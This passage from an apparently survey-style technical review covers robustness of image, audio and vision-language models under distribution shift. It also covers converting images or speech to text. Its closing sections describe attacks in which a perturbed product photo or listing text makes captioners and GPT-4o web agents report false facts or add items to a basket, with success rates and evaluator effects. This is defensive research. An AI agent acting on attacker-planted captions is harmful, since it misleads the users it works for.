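An adversarially trained model can also be attacked on a kind of picture that it never saw in training. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured robustness, meaning accuracy under attack, in this situation for 706 image classifiers, most of them adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. It used the type of attack each model had trained on, but applied it to corrupted pictures (15 kinds of corruption) and pictures from other sources.

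The CIFAR-10 models trained at a budget of 8/255 were on average 18 percentage points less robust on shifted pictures than on ordinary ones. Fog lowered robustness by 30 points and low contrast by 32, but Gaussian noise lowered it by only 9. Yin and colleagues' account may also explain this difference. They found that successful attacks on an adversarially trained model act mostly on low frequencies, where fog has already damaged the picture.

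Some losses of robustness under noise are much larger than the average. One method, HAT, lost 46 points under Gaussian noise. Testing only on clean pictures would not have revealed this weakness, because HAT's robustness there was a respectable 60.9%.

Li and colleagues report that the most robust models lose the most under shift, and they describe diminishing returns. Their top model's robustness fell about 31 points, from 70.7% to an average of 40.1% across shifted data and unfamiliar attacks, while a much weaker model's fell 18 points, from 43.3% to 25.0%. But the two models kept similar shares of their robustness, 57% and 58%, so the larger drop mostly reflects a higher starting point. The strong model was still well ahead after the shift.

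For most shifts, a straight line predicts a model's robustness on shifted pictures from its robustness on ordinary ones. The slope of this line shows how much of an improvement carries over. For fog on ImageNet it is roughly 0.1, so a gain of 10 points on ordinary pictures brings only about 1 point in fog. Li and colleagues also extended the lines to a hypothetical model with perfect robustness on ordinary pictures:

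predicted ceiling = slope × 100 + intercept

For shifted pictures, this gives ceilings of 66% on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure requires extending the line from about 71%, the best robustness in the ranking, to 100%, and nobody knows whether it stays straight. The ceilings are best read as a warning about current methods, since a new method might not follow the line.

### New budgets and new kinds of attack

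Li and colleagues then tested six unfamiliar attacks on ordinary pictures. Two still limit the size of the pixel changes, one with a larger limit of 12/255 and the other with a limit of 0.5 on the perturbation's Euclidean length. Of the other four, one shifts colours, one moves pixels slightly, and two limit the perceptual distance, which is a neural network's estimate of how different two pictures look to a person.

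The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of four CIFAR-10 models. The last two columns are averages over the attacks in each group.

| Training | Clean | Attack at 8/255 | Other pixel limits | Other kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at one budget | 83.4 | 49.4 | 45.5 | 19.1 |
| Average loss over four attacks | 86.8 | 39.9 | 41.7 | 25.0 |
| Perceptual attacks plus variation regularisation | 72.5 | 29.4 | 33.6 | 55.0 |
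| CARD-Deck, for corruptions | 96.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Robustness from ordinary PGD training carried over well to other pixel limits, though one of these, a Euclidean length of 0.5, was fairly mild. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.7. Against the other attacks, accuracy fell to 19.1%. Across all the models, robustness to the training attack predicted robustness to colour shifts well, but was almost unrelated to robustness against moved pixels or the stronger of the two perceptual attacks.

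Training on more attacks helped only to a limited extent. The model in the second row had trained on colour shifts and moved pixels, yet it reached only 25.0% on the group of attacks that includes them. The third did much better, but its training used the same kind of perceptual distance as two of the four test attacks. It also scored 20 points lower on robustness at 8/255 and 11 points lower on clean pictures than with PGD training. The first model is smaller than the second and third, so these differences don't come from training alone.

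A few methods improved on both measures. One of them, a combination of networks called AS, reached 69.5% at 8/255 and 46.7% across the six unfamiliar attacks, compared with 70.7% and 35.8% for the top-ranked model.

CARD-Deck, the top method on a leaderboard for common corruptions, had 83.5% accuracy on shifted images but almost none under adversarial attack. High accuracy on corruptions such as fog and noise therefore doesn't imply any protection against an attacker.

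There is less evidence for vision-language models. Malik and colleagues attacked their adversarially tuned LLaVA with two other search methods at 8/255, and the results were consistent with those of their usual attack. The model's robustness therefore doesn't depend on one search method, but all three methods searched within the same pixel budget. FARE⁴ partly withstood their targeted attack at 4/255 and mostly failed at 8/255, while the encoders adversarially pretrained on web images and captions largely withstood it at both budgets. None of these tests includes legible writing in the picture, attacks that move pixels, or perceptual attacks. The classifiers' robustness carried over least reliably to the last two.

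### What happens to reading?

A new task can reveal damage that does not show on the training task. FARE and Sim-CLIP adjust their encoders on ImageNet photographs, and recognising an object such as a goldfish does not require reading. TextVQA tests reading with questions about writing in photographs, such as the brand name on a bottle. OKVQA contains picture questions that require general knowledge. The table shows LLaVA's scores on clean pictures with different encoders, as measured by Malik and colleagues.

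| Image encoder | OKVQA | TextVQA | Share of ordinary CLIP's TextVQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 56.3 | 42.9 | 1.00 |
| FARE⁴ | 52.4 | 31.0 | 0.72 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 53.0 | 24.9 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet alone | 45.0 | 9.8 | 0.23 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 53.8 | 39.0 | 0.91 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 54.9 | 42.3 | 0.99 |
| AdvXL-H | 51.2 | 21.0 | 0.49 |

FARE⁴ scored 7% lower than ordinary CLIP on OKVQA but 28% lower on TextVQA. The encoder trained on ImageNet alone scored less than a quarter as high as CLIP on TextVQA. Malik and colleagues retrained LLaVA's later layers for every encoder, so an unfamiliar embedding format can't explain the lower scores. Those layers can't recover letters that the encoder has discarded.

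The main evidence that robustness need not reduce generality is AdvXLCLIP-H, which was trained on adversarially altered web images and their captions and scored 42.3, almost the same as ordinary CLIP. Adversarial training reduces a model's use of fine detail, which could make it worse at reading text because letters consist of fine strokes. But web captions sometimes repeat the words in a picture, which probably trains the encoder to preserve them.

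AdvXLCLIP-H is larger than ordinary CLIP, which weakens the reply. AdvXLCLIP-L, which has the same architecture as CLIP, scored 3.9 points lower than CLIP. With only 500 pictures, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the true drop at equal size could be close to zero or well over 4 points.

The best clue to the cause comes from AdvXL-H, which is AdvXLCLIP-H after a further round of adversarial training on ImageNet's labels. This round halved the TextVQA score, from 42.3 to 21.0, but lowered the OKVQA score by less than 4 points. Adversarial training on captions had left the ability to read text in images almost intact, so the narrow range of ImageNet's labels is a more likely cause than adversarial training in general. Fine-tuning the same encoder on ImageNet's labels without any attacks would settle the question, since an equal loss of reading ability would rule out adversarial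 training as the cause.

A model that can still read text in clean images can read it poorly under attack. Under the ensemble attack at 8/255, AdvXLCLIP-H scored 17.8 on TextVQA and FARE⁴ scored 5.7.

### Missing video can teach a model to ignore video

Modality dropout has a distinct failure, which researchers described in detail for audio-visual speech recognition in 2024. These systems transcribe speech from sound and video of the speaker's lips. The video is most useful when other people are talking or the room is noisy. Because cameras drop frames and hands cover mouths, developers often blank out some video frames during training.

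In *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained five Mandarin speech recognisers with video frame removal rates from 0 to 0.7. They tested each one on inputs ranging from complete video to none. Recognisers trained with higher removal rates made fewer errors when most or all of the video was missing, but more errors when it was complete or nearly complete.

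The reason appears to be that the model learns to do without the lips. As the training rate rose, the recogniser's transcripts became more similar to those of a system that only hears the sound, and so did its internal representations. Dai and colleagues describe this with three shares of the information behind a decision:

α + β + γ = 1

where α is the share found only in the audio, β the share found only in the video, and γ the share common to both. Dropping video frames raises α and lowers β and γ. They measured the growing similarity to the audio-only system but not the three shares themselves, so this part remains a hypothesis.

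The failure is easy to miss in a test that only removes video frames, because losing video doesn't affect a recogniser that ignores it. The failure appears when the audio becomes unreliable, which is the situation the camera was added to handle.

Dai and colleagues' remedy starts with a teacher model trained on complete video. A student with the same architecture then trains on incomplete video, with an extra loss

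L = L_task + λ · KL( S_teacher, S_student )

S is a model's internal representation, converted to a set of proportions by a softmax. KL measures how far the teacher's and student's proportions differ, and λ sets the weight of the extra loss. The teacher always receives the complete video. To match it, the student has to infer the missing information from neighbouring frames and the sound, which discourages it from ignoring the video. When a recording has no video at all, small add-on modules switch the model to a different decision method. Dai and colleagues report leading results on two Mandarin datasets, without the usual drop in performance on complete video.

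Which modality the developer drops also matters. According to Dai and colleagues, earlier studies found that removing parts of the dominant modality reduces the bias and slightly improves results on complete inputs. This fits the robot experiment with targeted dropout, where removing the modality the model relied on most worked much better than removing one at random.

### Modalities that contradict each other

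Modality dropout prepares a model for a missing input, which is easy to recognise because it is replaced by a row of zeros or a special token, whereas a wrong input looks normal. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (Chen, Chakka and colleagues, 2025) introduces MMA-Bench, a test built from 658 short videos in which a visible object makes the sound. Each video also has a copy with the sound of something else, such as a church bell over a video of a barking dog. The model must answer one question about what the video shows and another about what it sounds like.

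The table shows accuracy in per cent with the original sound, then with the wrong one. The last row shows results for Qwen2.5-Omni after the tuning that Chen and colleagues propose.

| Model | Question about the picture | Question about the sound |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9 → 95.3 | 60.4 → 25.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 92.9 → 83.7 | 57.4 → 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7 → 58.7 | 46.6 → 25.2 |
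| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, tuned | 94.7 → 94.4 | 88.1 → 79.8 |

The three untuned models, all from 2025, did much worse on sound when the picture contradicted it. Text influenced Qwen2.5-Omni even more than pictures did. When Chen and colleagues placed a short false caption before the question, the model's accuracy fell to 37.8% for pictures and 12.0% for sound.

They describe this as over-reliance on text and add that 81% of the model's attention weight went to text tokens. The false captions are better evidence than the attention weights, because the prompt includes the question and all the possible answers as text, and a model has to attend heavily to this text even if it judges the video correctly. But a user who supplies a caption may expect the model to believe it.

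The tuning uses 1,207 matched clips, plus ten versions of each with the wrong sound. The model trains with LoRA to answer both questions correctly, so it has to learn which input each question is about. The next table shows the model's accuracy before and after tuning on disturbances that this training didn't include.

| Disturbance | Question about the picture | Question about the sound |
|---|---|---|
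| Sound removed | 71.5 → 95.3 | 54.4 → 16.2 |
| Picture blacked out | 45.3 → 8.5 | 33.7 → 82.5 |
| False caption | 37.8 → 91.9 | 12.0 → 28.6 |
| 10,000 random tokens of text | 63.7 → 78.0 | 34.8 → 28.4 |

Two of the drops in accuracy are welcome. Before tuning, the model answered 54.4% of the sound questions correctly on silent clips, presumably by guessing from the picture, compared with 46.6% with the sound on. After tuning, it mostly stopped answering these questions correctly on silent clips. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model ever reported that the sound was missing or only gave wrong answers.

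With false captions, the benefit of tuning carried over almost completely to questions about the picture but only weakly to questions about the sound, which the tuned model still got wrong more than 70% of the time. With irrelevant text, it did slightly worse on sound questions than before tuning. Learning to choose between picture and sound therefore didn't teach the model to ignore misleading text in general.

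Chen and colleagues also tested the tuned model on AVHBench, a separate benchmark for whether models report sounds or objects that aren't there. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 79.9% for sounds and from 80.7% to 85.3% for objects. It stayed at 49.6% for judging whether picture and sound belong together, about what guessing would achieve if yes and no were equally common.

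## Where does text conversion fail under distribution shift?

A captioner leaves out most of what is in an image, and the language model can't use details missing from the caption. A noise-trained model can also lose information it needs. In fog, for example, it can fail because it has learned to ignore the wrong part of the image.

### The limit on what a caption can carry

Let X be a photo, Y the correct answer to a question about it, and T = c(X) the caption. Mutual information, written I and measured in bits, is the amount that one variable reveals about another. If the captioner works from the photo alone, then

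I(T; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

This is the data-processing inequality. Processing a photo can preserve or lose information about the answer, but it can't add any. The loss is

I(X; Y) − I(T; Y) = I(X; Y | T)

which is what the photo would still reveal to someone who had already read the caption. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, uses the same difference for speech, with a recording in place of the photo and a transcript in place of the caption.

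Suppose a photo is equally likely to show three or four parcels, and the question is how many there are. The photo shows the answer, so it carries one bit of information about it, while the caption "several parcels on a doorstep" carries none. If the captioner gives a number but miscounts one time in ten, the caption carries about 0.53 bits, and no language model using only that caption can be right more than 90% of the time.

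The inequality applies to every processing step, including the image encoder of a model that takes the photo directly. It also concerns the best possible reader, whereas a real model may do better with a caption than with the original, because the caption states plainly what the model would otherwise have to extract. In *CapMem* (2026), a benchmark of questions about first-person video, GPT-5.2 answered more accurately from its own captions of 30-second segments than from the video, while Gemini 3 Flash did better with the video. Each result held for all four question types: objects, their attributes, their positions and actions.

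### What captions leave out

In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the loss using 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images. A vision-language model describes each image without seeing the questions, and a text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, answers them from the description. On most questions, Qwen2.5-72B can also reply that the description doesn't contain the answer. This earns 1/K + 0.05 points on a question with K options, slightly more than a random guess earns on average.

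On a question with four options, a caption that never mentions what the question is about can still score 30%. Yang and colleagues report that captions of everyday photos scored only 45% on distances, 52% on orientation and 58% on relative position. The captions scored 55% on texture and material, compared with 75% on colour and size. Captions of product pages scored 85% on brand names but 68% on fine print.

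These scores probably overstate the loss for many applications. The benchmark leaves out questions that a language model could answer without the image, so the remaining ones depend heavily on visual detail. Predicting how quickly someone will adopt a dog, for example, doesn't require knowing which way the dog is facing.

Longer captions help only up to a point. When the average length rose from 21 to 317 words, accuracy rose by 33.8 percentage points. Another 154 words added only 0.35 points.

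*Read Before You Use* (2026) measured a similar loss in systems that store images for later questions. It replaced 245 images, each sufficient to answer a particular question, with captions. Only 60.8% of GPT-4o-mini's captions and 67.3% of Qwen3-VL-4B's were still sufficient. In one case, the captions mentioned a whiteboard calendar's contents but not which dates someone had crossed out, which was needed to answer the question.

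### The question has to come first

ECSO reduces this loss by showing the captioner the question, as in the example of the two elephants. To measure the benefit, Gou and colleagues replaced this guided prompt with a plain request for a caption. ShareGPT4V-7B scored 66.5 on MMBench without ECSO, 66.1 with guided captions and 65.8 with plain ones.

The differences look trivial because the self-check triggered a conversion on only 4.24% of these questions. If all of the loss comes from those questions, guided captions lowered the score on them by about 9 points and general captions by about 17. Rounding could shift either estimate by about 2 points, and some of the loss may come from ECSO's instruction to answer harmlessly.

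A guided caption can only be written if the question is known while the image is still available. An insurer that stores captions and deletes the photos can't write new captions when a new question comes up. *RAVEN* (2026), which describes a memory system for robots, gives an example in which a captioner describes chicken thighs as "meat in a refrigerator", so a later search for chicken thighs can fail. RAVEN instead stores image embeddings with the time and place.

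A developer who tries to anticipate every question may get less accurate answers. Yang and colleagues tested a prompt that listed the kinds of information each domain requires. The captions grew to about 650 words, but accuracy was on average 10.8 points lower than with a simple request for a very long description. GPT-5's score on documents fell from 90.0 to 72.4. The models tended to fill in the list like a form, with little detail under each heading.

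### The shift moves into the converter

When a system starts to receive a new kind of image, its captioner may describe the unfamiliar scenes vaguely or wrongly, but just as fluently as before. The language model still receives ordinary text, so it has little sign that anything is wrong.

The size of the loss depends strongly on the domain. The table shows how many points each model lost in Yang and colleagues' experiments when the answers came from its captions instead of the images.

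| Captioning model | Product pages | Documents | Everyday photos | Robot and first-person scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 11.3 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0 | 10.1 | 12.0 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 4.9 | 10.1 | 12.1 | 17.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.8 | 8.5 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 25.0 | 28.7 | 34.1 | 41.8 |

Replacing images with Claude Sonnet 4.5's captions lowered accuracy by about 9 points on product pages and 29 points on a household robot's images, so a developer who tested only on product pages would underestimate the loss on the robot. A model's accuracy on images is also a poor guide to the quality of its captions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B differed by only 1.1 points when they answered from the images, but by 17.2 points when the answers came from their captions.

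Some of the loss may come from switching models, since each model answered the image questions itself but Qwen2.5-72B answered all the questions from captions. The baseline also favours GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, because questions were added without human review only if both models chose the intended answer from the image. This raises their image scores and therefore their apparent loss. The benchmark doesn't include medical scans, satellite pictures or deliberately corrupted images, so it doesn't measure the loss under those shifts.

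A developer can check whether the converter is causing the errors by replacing its captions with correct ones. *Caption This, Reason That* (2025) describes a test of this kind that gives a model either accurate descriptions of the objects and their locations or the model's own captions. If the model answers well from the accurate descriptions but badly from its own captions, the captions have lost the information. If it does badly with both, better captions won't be enough.

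### Different photos, same caption

In captioning collapse, a captioner gives different images the same or nearly the same caption. Suppose it captions photos of ten different dogs "a brown dog on a tiled floor", and six of the dogs are adopted quickly. A predictor given only the caption can do no better than predict quick adoption for all ten and be right about six, even though the photos might have shown that the other four were injured.

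Tsai and colleagues designed adversarial prompting partly to counter this problem, which they link to the fact that a single image has many valid descriptions. They also cite a finding that vision-language models can collapse when they train only on polished, machine-written captions. But they didn't measure how similar GPT-4-Vision's captions of the PetFinder photos were, so their results don't show that collapse occurred or that adversarial prompting fixed it.

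Rewriting a caption can't restore a lost distinction. If a language model turns a caption T into a new version T′ without access to the photo or another input, the data-processing inequality applies again:

I(T′; Y) ≤ I(T; Y)

Training on varied wording may stop a predictor from relying on particular phrases, but it doesn't help the predictor tell two dogs apart when their captions are identical. A more direct test for collapse would show people a caption with several similar photos and count how often they pick the one it was written for.

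Stable captions are useful against noise, but a captioner can also be stable because it gives different images the same caption. For example, its captions would be perfectly stable but nearly useless if it wrote "a dog" for every dog.

### Plausible invention

A language model that summarises damaged inputs can also add information that none of them contains. Tsai and colleagues give an example of this, apparently without intending to. They deleted random words from an adoption advertisement for a Chihuahua called Jack Jack, leaving fragments such as "special care skin which hair to Vet". The summary reasonably includes his need for special skin and fur care, but it also adds an instruction to contact the advertiser by WhatsApp for more information or photos. The displayed text, table and photo description don't mention WhatsApp.

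The language model may have copied this from an example in its prompt or inferred it from similar advertisements. Tsai and colleagues present the summary as a successful reconstruction of the noisy text but don't show the undamaged advertisement, so readers can't check the summary against it.

In their second example, the summary does recover missing information. The table for a dog called Filo had lost the columns for colour and fur length, but the summary still described a light brown, short coat, as did the description of Filo's photo. The summary also includes a small invention, an instruction for adopters to call "the number provided". The displayed advertisement includes an instruction to call but no number.

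Recovered and invented details look the same in the finished text. To tell them apart, a developer could require the language model to identify the input that supports each statement, then check a sample of statements against those inputs. Prediction accuracy is a poor check because a summary can get a detail wrong, such as how to contact a dog's owner, without much effect on the prediction of how quickly the dog finds a home. Such errors matter if people also read the summary.

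Invented details are probably more harmful under distribution shift. A language model tends to fill gaps with whatever is common in its training data, which is less likely to be correct on a new website or in another country.

### Speech in background noise

Speech transcription is probably the most widely used form of text conversion. Many voice assistants transcribe what the user says and pass the transcript to a language model. Direct audio models instead give the language model features from an audio encoder, so the system doesn't have to reduce the speech to a single transcript.

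Billa compared both types on six tasks. The transcription system combined OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper-large-v3 with Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows percentage accuracy on clean recordings for five of the tasks.

| Task | Transcription + Qwen2.5-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio | Phi-4-Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 85.0 | 83.6 | 83.3 | 80.5 | 81.5 |
| Sentiment | 88.5 | 89.7 | 85.3 | 82.2 | 82.0 |
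| Common sense | 79.3 | 80.2 | 70.5 | 62.8 | 61.1 |
| Emotion | 51.8 | 51.9 | 39.8 | 43.6 | 30.2 |
| Sarcasm | 60.0 | 68.1 | 57.7 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

The transcription system beat the three open direct models on every task except sarcasm, where Phi-4-Multimodal was one point ahead. It also lost less accuracy in noise. With a babble of other voices as loud as the speaker (0 decibels), it lost 0.5 to 4.2 points on the tasks that depend only on the words, while the direct models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on sentiment and common sense. Gemini's accuracy on sentiment fell from 90.4% to 80.2%, taking it from 2.0 points ahead of the transcription system to 5.6 points behind. Billa attributes the difference to Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours of varied audio.

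Direct models may also rely on transcribing speech internally. Billa paired Whisper with the same language model that Ultravox uses and compared the two systems' mistakes on news topics. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Billa also removed the parts of Ultravox's internal representation that predict words, and its accuracy fell to almost zero on every task. Removing random parts of the same size lowered its accuracy on news topics only from 82.9% to 78.9%.

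Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, found the opposite under noise. They used a synthetic voice to read 1,500 Korean questions, each paired with a written passage containing the answer. They compared a system combining Whisper-large-v3 and Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a direct audio model built on the same language model. The F1 scores, given here out of 100, measure the overlap between a system's answer and the correct one.

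| Speech relative to noise | Wrong characters in transcript | Transcription | Direct audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3% | 81.3 | 85.0 |
| +5 decibels | 7% | 79.5 | 84.0 |
| 0 decibels | 11% | 76.1 | 81.4 |
| −5 decibels | 26% | 66.6 | 73.5 |
| −10 decibels | 50% | 51.8 | 63.0 |

Part of the direct model's lead probably comes from Qwen2.5-Omni's additional training rather than from avoiding transcription. Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.9 with the original written questions, still 3.1 points below the direct model's score on clean speech, even though a synthetic voice adds nothing useful to the words. After subtracting those 3.1 points, direct audio helps mainly in heavy noise, with an estimated advantage of 0.6 points on clean speech, 2.2 at 0 decibels and 8.1 at −10 decibels.

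A single wrong character can change the meaning of a Korean question, because one syllable often carries a unit of meaning. In one example, a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty became a question about the "first" dynasty. Jung and Choi found 1,206 transcripts with exactly one wrong character. Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched the correct ones exactly in 53% of these cases, compared with 73% for the full set of written questions.

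A better language model couldn't make up for bad transcripts. In the heaviest noise, four language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters kept only 63% to 71% of the F1 scores they had achieved on the written questions. When Jung and Choi added a warning that the transcript might contain errors, the scores of the two largest models changed by at most 0.6 points and those of the other two fell by up to 3.7 points.

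Several differences could explain why the two studies conflict. Billa used English speech and competing voices, while Jung and Choi used Korean speech and clips from the noise part of the same sound library. They also tested different direct models. Both studies used synthetic voices in their noise tests, so neither settles how the systems compare on a real phone call.

### Accents and tone of voice

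*Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) is a broader comparison of speech translation that tests 12 transcription systems, 6 direct audio language models and 4 direct translation models without a language model. It covers 13 language pairs and 9 conditions, including background noise, accents and emotional speech. For Mandarin, the same people read the same passages in the standard language and in their own dialect, so differences in content can't explain a drop in quality.

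Transcription systems were the most reliable overall, but the newest direct audio language models matched or beat them in some settings. The overall ranking combines all nine conditions, so it doesn't show which type is better for a particular accent.

Even a perfect transcript leaves out how someone spoke. *AzeroS* (2026) compared systems from the Qwen2.5 family on VoiceBench, which mainly tests the content of speech. The language model scored 77.52 when given text and 76.05 when given transcribed speech, while AzeroS, which processes speech directly, scored 72.91. On AIR-Bench, where emotion, tone and speaking style matter, the transcription systems did poorly and the direct models did better.

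This seems to conflict with Billa's results on emotion, where transcription beat all the open direct models. Those recordings came from the television series *Friends*, and the words of a scripted line often reveal the speaker's mood. Billa also found that Ultravox retained information about pitch and loudness but barely used it, so access to the sound helps only if a model has learned to use it.

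Pronunciation training shows the loss most clearly. In *Unlocking Large Audio-Language Models for Interactive Language Learning* (2026), systems that combined a speech recogniser with Mistral-7B detected only 3.4% to 6.8% of mispronunciations. The rate fell from 4.9% with the small version of Whisper to 3.4% with the large one, probably because a better recogniser more often writes the word the learner meant, which hides the mistake. Coping with unusual pronunciation helps a voice assistant understand accents, but it makes the same converter less suitable for a language tutor.

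### When losing information helps

Text conversion can improve transfer if it removes details that are irrelevant to the answer. Suppose a photo X consists of content S and style N, and only S affects the correct answer Y. A caption that describes S completely and leaves out N loses nothing useful:

I(T; Y) = I(X; Y)

A predictor trained on captions that omit a photo's style can't learn an accidental link between style and answer. If the expensive flats in the training data have professional photos, an image-based predictor may base its estimates on the lighting and then undervalue a good flat with a bad photo. A caption that lists only the rooms and the view would prevent this. In practice, a captioner may still describe the flat as "bright and elegant", which passes information about the photo's style to the predictor.

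When the modality changed, TAMML's accuracy fell less with captions than with embeddings from the same model, which is some evidence that captions transfer better. But TAMML trained and tested within each dataset, so this doesn't show that captions help when the photos come from a new domain. *CaptionQA* and *CapMem* don't test this either, because they compare captions with the original images or video without training a predictor in one domain and testing it in another. A direct test would train one predictor on captions and another on embeddings of photos of flats in one city, then compare how much accuracy each loses in a different city.

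Text conversion also makes it easier to adapt a system to a new domain, because a developer can replace the converter and keep the language model. Tsai and colleagues mention two systems of this kind, OphGLM and ChatCAD, which turn medical images into diagnostic reports. A hospital could use a specialised converter where a general captioner would miss the relevant signs, but it would need to know in advance which images require one.

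## Can an attacker mislead the converter?

Text conversion keeps a perturbed picture away from the language model, but the captioner still has to process it. A captioner is a vision model and can make the same mistakes as any other. If a claimant alters the photo of a damaged car and the captioner writes "a silver car in good condition", the language model receives an ordinary but false sentence. Without the photo, even a perfect language model can't detect the error unless another input contradicts it.

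Such an attack has to succeed twice:

P(success) = P(false caption) × P(language model acts on it, given a false caption)

A better language model can lower only the second factor. If the caption contains a suspicious instruction, the model may ignore it. If the caption only misstates a fact, the second factor will usually be high, because the system depends on the language model treating the captions as true.

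### Caption scores under attack

An attack on LLaVA's captions also directly tests LLaVA as a converter. The caption averages given earlier for Malik and colleagues combine two datasets, while the table shows their results for COCO alone. Scores are CIDEr on 500 photos, multiplied by 100. The last column is the score under the ensemble attack divided by the same model's clean score.

| Image encoder | Clean | Single attack, 4/255 | Single attack, 8/255 | Ensemble attack, 8/255 | Retained |
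|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 121.3 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 0.01 |
| FARE⁴ | 108.7 | 67.2 | 48.6 | 17.9 | 0.16 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 102.3 | 81.0 | 53.1 | 0.44 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, adversarial tuning | 112.8 | 102.5 | 84.1 | 56.2 | 0.50 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 122.7 | 109.7 | 87.8 | 57.2 | 0.47 |

With ordinary CLIP, captions produced under attack shared almost nothing with human descriptions of the same photos. AdvXLCLIP-H, the best adversarially pretrained encoder, kept 89% of its clean score under the weakest attack in the table but less than half under the strongest. It also had the highest clean score, so building a converter on it does not reduce caption quality on COCO, though the encoder is larger than CLIP's.

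The choice of encoder seems to matter more than the choice of language model. Malik and colleagues also tested OpenFlamingo, which has a different language model and feeds image features to it differently. AdvXLCLIP-L again had a higher average of clean and attacked scores than ordinary CLIP and FARE⁴ on every task.

CIDEr only roughly measures the damage a false caption can do. "A silver car with a dented rear door" and "a silver car with a spotless rear door" share seven of their eight words, but they lead to opposite decisions on an insurance claim. A retained performance of 0.47 therefore doesn't mean 47% of the decisions would stay the same. A very low score doesn't prove the attacker controls the outcome either, because a garbled caption may lead to a human reviewing the claim.

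Targeted attacks better measure an attacker's control over the output. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) had full access to BLIP, an older captioner, and made it produce chosen captions 94% to 96% of the time by changing about 1.2% of the image. On LLaVA, targeted attacks succeeded almost every time with ordinary CLIP, but the adversarially pretrained encoders largely withstood them. The target captions in the LLaVA tests were whole sentences unrelated to the photo. Changing only "dented" to "spotless" may require a smaller perturbation, so an encoder that withstands whole-sentence attacks could still fail against a one-word change.

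### Captions made web agents easier to mislead

A web agent is a language model that browses, clicks and types for a user. Wu, Shah and colleagues (*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, 2024) tested whether someone who controls one picture on a page can mislead such an agent. They wrote 200 tasks for simulated shopping, classified-advert and forum sites. The attacker might be a seller who wants the agent to report the wrong colour for a product or put the product in the user's basket. The seller can alter only one product photo, which takes up less than 5% of the page, and can change each colour value by at most 16/256.

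The agents ran on GPT-4o and received a screenshot and the page's text. In some versions, the text also included a caption for each picture. In the last row, the attacker writes in the listing's text instead of altering its photo.

| Agent | Attacker's access to the captioner | Captions with the attacker's message | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot, no captions | No captioner | None | 10% |
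| GPT-4o writes the captions | None | 38% | 19% |
| An open model writes the captions | Full | 92% | 31% |
| Attack through the listing's text | Not needed | Not applicable | 40% |

Captions made the agent easier to mislead. The first two rows give the fairest comparison, because in both cases the attacker had no access to GPT-4o's weights and prepared the altered photo on other models. Between those rows, adding captions nearly doubled the attack's success rate. The further rise to 31% partly reflects the attacker's full access to the open captioner, but such access is realistic because many converters have public weights.

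Part of the reason may be the size of the picture. A captioner receives the product photo on its own, while an agent without captions receives it as a small part of a screenshot. In a separate simulation, Wu and colleagues doubled the width of the attacked picture in a large image, and the attack's success rate rose from 29% to 40%. When they instead added text that accurately described the original picture, the rate fell from 29% to 13%. Text can therefore protect an agent if the text doesn't come from the attacked picture.

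With the open captioner, GPT-4o acted on only about a third of the false captions (31 of every 92), but it could also see the screenshot. Full text conversion would remove the screenshot, so the model would have less reason to doubt a caption. Wu and colleagues treat 92% as the upper limit for a model that follows every caption perfectly. They didn't test a text-only agent, but its rate probably lies between 31% and 92%.

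GPT-4o and its predecessor GPT-4V are old models, and these percentages may not apply to current agents. The second factor in the formula depends on the model, because the same kind of attack succeeded 67% of the time against GPT-4V. But replacing the language model would not correct the 92% of captions that were already false.

Having another model check the agent's work can make attacks more successful if both depend on the same converter, because the checker can approve the attacker's action and reject the right one. Wu and colleagues tested an evaluator that reviews what the agent did and can order a second attempt. Without the evaluator, attacks succeeded 31% of the time. The rate fell to 25% when the evaluator had the correct caption, but rose to 36% when it had the same false caption as the agent. A version that rates several possible actions before the agent takes one gave similar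 results, 26% with the correct caption and 38% with the false one.

Rewording the captions with GPT-4o lowered the success rate only to 27.5%, as expected, since a paraphrase of a false statement is still false. Comparing two captioners cut the rate close to zero. In this check, GPT-4o wrote a new caption for each picture and overrode the existing text if the two disagreed. But that attack targeted only the open captioner. When the attacker targeted GPT-4o, 38% of its captions carried the attacker's message, so Wu and colleagues give 38% as the upper limit for a determined attacker. The check also adds a model call for every picture, and 70% of the pages in their tests had more than ten pictures.

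### Do attacks carry over to other captioners?

An attacker often doesn't know which captioner a system uses or what happens to a file after the upload. *Demystifying Prompt Stealing Attacks against Synthetic Video* (Huang, Amgain and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which both unknowns made a perturbation fail completely. The roles are reversed in this study, where the owner of a computer-generated video perturbs it to stop others from captioning it and reusing the caption as a prompt to make similar videos.

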